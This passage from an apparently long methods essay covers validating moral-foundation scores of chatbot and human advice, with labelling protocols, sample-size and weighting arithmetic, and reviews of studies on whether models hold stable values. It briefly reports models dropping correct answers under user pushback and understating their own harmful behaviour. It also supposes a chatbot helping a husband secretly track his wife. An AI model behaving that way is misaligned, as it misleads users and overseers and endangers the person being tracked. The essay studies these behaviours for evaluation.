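4. Mix the texts and hide their sources. After the labelling, ask readers to guess who wrote each text. The researcher can also tell a randomly chosen group the true sources, to see whether this changes their labels.

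5. Have at least three people label each text for every foundation, with the same number for both sources, and keep their individual labels. Ask them to highlight the words that led to each label, as Trager and colleagues did. The highlights can show whether people found care in the advice itself or in a stock opening.

6. Choose the instrument's thresholds using one part of the labelled sample, then keep them fixed. Thresholds tuned on the texts used for testing make an instrument look better than it is.

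7. Use the remaining texts to estimate sensitivity and specificity for each foundation and source. The researcher can then correct the scores for known errors.

8. Test for measurement invariance. Compare the instrument's scores for human and chatbot replies in which the same share of readers found care. If the chatbot replies score higher, the instrument probably favours their style.

9. Repeat the check when the model, the prompt or the instrument changes. This applies to an LLM annotator too, since its provider may update it.

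In step 5, recruiting people of different ages and genders may not provide a range of moral outlooks. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of online "canceling", found no significant relationship between annotators' demographic traits and their scores on a moral foundations questionnaire. That doesn't prove there is no relationship, but a researcher who wants a range of moral outlooks should measure them directly.

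Noisy labels can make an invariant instrument fail step 8. Suppose 30% of human replies and 60% of chatbot replies express care, and the instrument has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 for both. If one reader with the same error rates labels each reply, about 77% of the human replies labelled as care will truly express it, compared with 92% of the chatbot replies. If the reader and the instrument make independent mistakes, the instrument will appear to have a sensitivity of 0.64 on human text and 0.75 on chatbot text. Having more readers label each text would reduce this false difference.

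### How many texts to label

The uncertainty in a sensitivity estimate depends on how many labelled texts express the foundation. The approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the sensitivity and n is the number of texts that readers say express the foundation. With a sensitivity near 0.80 and 100 such texts, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.16 / 100), or about 8 percentage points either way.

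If loyalty appears in 5% of replies, a random sample needs about 2,000 replies from each source to find 100 that express it. With two sources and three readers per reply, that makes 12,000 readings. Readers can label all five foundations at once, and the more common foundations will have smaller margins of error because more replies express them.

Comparing the two sources is harder. With 100 loyal replies from each, the margin of error for the difference in sensitivity is about 11 points, so the test might not detect it if the instrument missed an extra 10% of the loyal replies from one source. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 490 loyal replies per source, or about 9,800 replies per source if they were drawn at random.

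The sample of 2,000 measures specificity much more precisely than sensitivity, because about 1,900 of the replies don't express loyalty. If specificity is 0.90, the margin is about 1.3 points. This precision matters when a foundation is rare. If loyalty appears in 5% of replies, an 8-point drop in sensitivity lowers the share of replies flagged by only 0.4 points, while an 8-point drop in specificity raises it by 7.6. A researcher who only wants to know how common loyalty is may therefore not need all 2,000.

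### Targeted sampling

Researchers can find rare cases with fewer labels by sampling more heavily from texts likely to contain them. They then have to weight each text by 1 divided by its probability of selection, because the labelled sample no longer resembles the collection.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 chatbot replies express loyalty. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 1,350 replies, of which 400 truly express loyalty, and misses the other 100. The researcher labels 300 flagged and 300 unflagged replies:

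| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 1,350 | 8,650 |
| Labelled replies | 300 | 300 |
| Loyal replies expected in the labelled sample | 89 | 3.5 |
| Weight per labelled reply | 4.5 | 28.8 |
| Weighted total of loyal replies | 400 | 100 |

Without the weights, the sensitivity would appear to be 89 / 92.5, or 96%. The weighted totals give 400 / 500, the correct 80%.

The weighted estimate is correct on average but very uncertain, because it depends heavily on the three or four loyal replies found among the unflagged ones. Its margin of error is about 17 points, compared with about 14 for 600 replies chosen at random. Selecting texts with the classifier under test works well for estimating its precision but poorly for finding what it misses.

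A broader screen, which selects replies that score above a low threshold on any of several instruments, works better. Suppose this produces a pool of 2,000 replies that includes everything the classifier flagged and 475 of the 500 loyal replies. Labelling 300 replies from the pool and 300 from the rest would reduce the margin to about 11 points. The researcher should screen the human replies separately and label some replies outside the pool for each source, because a screen that finds most loyal replies from people may miss many from a chatbot.

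## Does a moral score reveal a model's values?

A high care score for a chatbot's replies doesn't by itself establish that the model values care, even if the score perfectly matches what readers find in the replies. To value something, in the sense used here, is to give it weight reliably, across different situations and when it conflicts with other aims. This doesn't require feelings, so a language model could value care. But that would be a fact about what produced the text, and the instrument measures only the text.

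### Words and values in people

Studies of human writing have often treated moral language as a sign of the writer's own moral concerns. Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, tested this with 2,691 volunteers who completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and shared their Facebook posts (107,798 in total, about 40 per person). The researchers predicted people's questionnaire scores from their posts, and tested each model on people whose data they hadn't used to build it. The table shows how much of the variation in scores the posts explained.

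| Questionnaire score | MFD word counts | MFD 2.0 word counts | BERT vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1.0% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| Fairness | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Loyalty | 1.3% | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| Authority | 1.6% | 4.8% | 18.8% |
| Sanctity | 2.2% | 10.0% | 20.9% |

These percentages are easier to judge as guesses about pairs of people. Suppose we pick two people at random and guess that the one with the higher predicted score also has the higher questionnaire score. If both scores follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of r, the chance of being right is

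1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

An explained variation of 2.7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. A guess based on MFD 2.0 words about which of two people values care more would therefore be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for sanctity is 60%, or 65% with BERT vectors.

Even these results may overstate how well the word lists perform, because each prediction used all the dictionary's categories at once, so the prediction for care could draw on loyalty or authority words. The BERT vectors represent everything a person writes, so predictions based on them can also draw on clues such as religion or age. Their better results suggest that people's language reflects their values, but not necessarily through its moral content.

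Fairness was the hardest concern to predict with every method. The fairness questions were the least consistent with one another, which limits how well any method could predict the answers. But adjusting for this would raise the BERT figure for fairness only to about 5%, compared with 24% for sanctity.

People may not moralise enough on Facebook for word counts to work well. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* reports that automatic classifiers found moral language in only 2.2% of 111,886 posts. At that rate, someone with 40 posts would have roughly one that contained moral language. Fairness made up almost half of the moral content, so a concern can be common in people's posts and still reveal little about who cares most about it.

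More text doesn't solve the problem, at least in Japan. In *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use*, Matsuo, Du and Sasahara (2021) collected the tweets of 304 Japanese people, averaging about 146,000 words per person, more than a hundred times as much as in the Facebook study. They used a Japanese version of the MFD. People's loyalty scores on the questionnaire had almost no correlation with their use of loyalty words (0.03), and their authority and sanctity scores didn't track the matching words either. Fairness scores had a higher correlation with the use of fairness words (0.25).

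People who scored high on fairness used more words from all five foundations, perhaps because they tweet more about politics, which would raise every moral count. These tweets gave little basis for inferring that a frequent user of loyalty words valued loyalty. The platform, language and dictionary all differ from those in the Facebook study, so it isn't surprising that fairness did best in one study and worst in the other. But the difference means that researchers can't apply the relationship between words and values measured in one human population to another, let alone to a chatbot.

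### What changes when the writer is a model

The people in these studies chose what to post about, but a chatbot writes what someone asks for, so its moral language depends heavily on the request. Simmons found that telling a model to argue as a liberal or a conservative changed its mix of moral words. If a company's hidden instructions tell its chatbot to be warm and supportive, the care score of its replies partly measures those instructions.

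Models can also express almost any value on demand. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas from Reddit with four possible actions, each written to reflect a different value from Schwartz's ten basic values. When they told four models to pick the action that best fitted a named value, the models succeeded 89% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers then told the models to answer as a person who strongly held that value. Accuracy fell most for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by an average of 3.9 points.

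Huang and colleagues call this drop "role-play resistance", but its small size seems more important than the fact that it occurred. A model that can play someone devoted to tradition and then someone devoted to pleasure can't hold both as its top priority, so a text that expresses one of these values is weak evidence that the model holds it.

People adapt to their audience too. A nurse may be gentler with patients than with her brother, but we can still call her caring because we know how she behaves in other settings, including ones where being kind requires a sacrifice. We could similarly define a model's values as whatever stays the same across its personas and tasks. That definition is reasonable, but we can't identify what stays the same from one set of replies to one kind of prompt.

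A model can also describe a moral view without acting on it. In van Nuenen's data, chatbots mentioned "red flags" but were less likely than people to recommend leaving. The replies to the woman whose husband monitors her phone could likewise show what readers see as real concern for her and still steer her towards staying.

### Questionnaires, judgments and choices

Some researchers ask models about their values directly and check whether the answers match the models' judgments of particular cases. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 68 short descriptions of wrongdoing. In the questionnaire, the model rates, for example, how relevant unfairness is to right and wrong. For the descriptions, it rates how wrong each act is, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers.

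In people, questionnaire answers explain 17% to 38% of the variation in these ratings, and those who care more about a moral foundation tend to rate violations of it more harshly. In the two models, the answers explained at most about 10% of the variation, and concern for a foundation rarely predicted how harshly the models rated violations of it. Nunes and colleagues concluded that the models were hypocrites.

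Their method makes this conclusion doubtful. They ran each model 200 times and treated every valid run as a separate participant. People's answers correlate because some people care more about fairness than others, but repeated runs of one model differ mostly by chance. A model that always gave fairness high importance and always condemned cheating, with a little random variation in both answers, would have consistent views, yet the correlation across its runs would be zero. The study is better evidence that these two old models didn't behave like a varied group of people than that they contradicted themselves.

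Jung and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different models with one another, and found weak or negative correlations between questionnaire answers and advice. Huang and colleagues avoided it by comparing the ten values within each model. They gave ten models a standard values questionnaire, then counted how often each model chose the action associated with each value across 3,000 dilemmas. The correlation between the two measures was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people who did a shorter version.

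These figures are less certain than they look. With only ten values, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to rule out chance, and the ten models made such similar choices that they hardly count as separate tests. The options may also have affected the results. Two language models wrote all the actions, and if the action for "power" was usually poor advice, most respondents would have avoided it however much they valued power. That would help explain why the choices of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more, and why the models' choices also correlated at 0.99 with the average person's.

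A more demanding test is to have models predict their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. They asked each model how often it would do this in various school subjects, and compared its predictions with the measured rates. Llama 3.3 predicted 0% for every subject.

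Across all the tests, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It was 0.09 when the question presented the situation as a conflict between the model's values. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.16. The models also understated their own harmful behaviour, but less so when the question was about AI in general.

The correlation measures how well a model predicts which situations make it more likely to misbehave. A model could correctly report that it is mostly honest and still score zero. Blandfort and Pawar also cite five studies in which models' stated preferences or values did predict behaviour in particular settings, but they object that those studies had no baseline for predicting a model's behaviour without asking it anything. In Blandfort and Pawar's own tests, the average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour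 with a correlation of 0.53. So when a model writes that it cares deeply about users' welfare, it may mostly be giving an accurate description of how AI assistants are supposed to talk.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* compares a text score with the same models' moral ratings. The 21 models rated how wrong the actions in 116 short scenarios were, and could add a comment explaining each rating. Compared with a sample of Americans, the models on average judged violations of care and fairness more harshly, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The study finds that differences in the models' moral language resemble differences in their ratings. But each comment explains a rating the model has just given, so the two should agree even if neither predicts what the model would do elsewhere.

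### Evidence from inside the models

Other results give stronger support for stable values. In the study by Huang and colleagues, rewording the prompt changed the models' choices by only about 2.5%, compared with 9.3% for their questionnaire answers. In the 21-model study, models from the same company also tended to give similar ratings, as we'd expect if training has a lasting effect.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looks for moral foundations in the internal workings of 14 open models. Each layer of a model represents a text as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists for about 200 short scenarios per foundation. They then calculated a "direction" for care, for example, by subtracting the average list for comparison scenarios from the average list for care scenarios. If the lists had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for care and (3,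 2) for the comparison scenarios, the direction would be (2, 0).

They then changed the numbers while the model answered a moral questionnaire:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, v is the care direction scaled to a length of 1, and α sets the strength of the change. A positive α should make the model endorse care more strongly, and a negative α less strongly. The researchers tested seven strengths, up to 20% of the state's usual size. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers moved in the expected direction, roughly in proportion to α. The interventions also shifted the models' answers about politics and Schwartz's values in ways moral psychology would predict. At these strengths, the largest drop in scores on a general knowledge test was just over two points.

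This is good evidence that the models represent moral categories internally and that these representations affect their answers. It would be hard to explain if the models only repeated moral phrases with nothing organised behind them. However, the figure of 68 out of 70 is somewhat generous, because the researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the strongest positive response among those that passed a test for linearity. A success therefore means that at least one layer responded as hoped.

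It is harder to show that a model values care than that it represents care. A model needs some representation of cruelty to recognise it in a story or to write a convincing villain. The study found directions for all five foundations even in base models, before any post-training. A base model will continue a cruel character's speech as readily as a kind character's, so its care direction seems to reflect knowledge of how people talk about harm more than a commitment to preventing it.

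The researchers also measured outcomes only with questionnaires. They calculated each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the available options, and the model didn't have to write an argument or carry out a task. In other studies, questionnaire answers have predicted models' choices poorly, so an intervention that raises the care score on a questionnaire could leave the model's advice unchanged.

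The results also don't validate lexicon scores. The researchers didn't use a lexicon to score any text that the altered models wrote, so the study can't show whether a high MFD score goes with a strong care direction. They used words from MFD 2.0 to check the meaning of some of the internal features they found, so using those features as evidence that MFD 2.0 is accurate would be circular.

The models' internal categories didn't fully match the theory behind the lexicons either. Moral Foundations Theory groups fairness with care, but in most of the models fairness was closer to loyalty and authority. If the foundations overlap inside a model, separate scores for its loyalty and authority language may not correspond to separate values.

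A researcher could test the connection by strengthening the care direction while a model writes advice. Readers would label the advice, and the researcher would score it with the lexicon. If the scores and the labels rose together, the lexicon would be responding to a real change in the moral content. The researcher would still need to check whether the model acted differently.

### Which claims need evidence about behaviour

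Many useful claims don't depend on what the model values. If millions of people ask chatbots about their marriages, the moral considerations they read in the replies matter, whatever produced them. The table separates claims that need only an accurate text score from those that need more.

| Claim | Evidence needed besides accurate text scores |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's replies express more care than people's replies to the same posts | None |
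| Users of an app mostly read appeals to care | A sample that reflects what users actually see |
| An update made the chatbot's replies less caring | Replies to the same prompts before and after |
| The replies make readers more caring | An experiment with readers |
| The model values care | Its choices across personas, tasks and conflicts between aims |
| The model will protect a user when it acts on her behalf | Tests of its actions in realistic settings |

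The husband who monitors his wife's phone might ask the same chatbot to help him install tracking software without her knowing. If it helps him, its sympathetic replies to her are poor evidence that it values her safety. A proper test would vary the request, since a model might refuse a blunt demand but agree when the husband says he is worried about her. The test would also give the model tools, such as access to the couple's phone account, and record what it does with them.

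Suppose chatbot A's advice has a care score of 0.6 and chatbot B's has 0.4, but B refuses the husband in 95 of 100 versions of the request, while A refuses him in only 60. Readers would find more care in A's advice, but the woman would be safer if her husband used B, which the text scores don't show.

Researchers could also test whether care scores predict such refusals across many models, as Kennedy and colleagues did with posts and questionnaires. The scores would have to predict a model's refusals better than the average behaviour of other models does. If nearly every chatbot refuses the husband, a high care score adds little to a prediction that a particular chatbot will refuse him.
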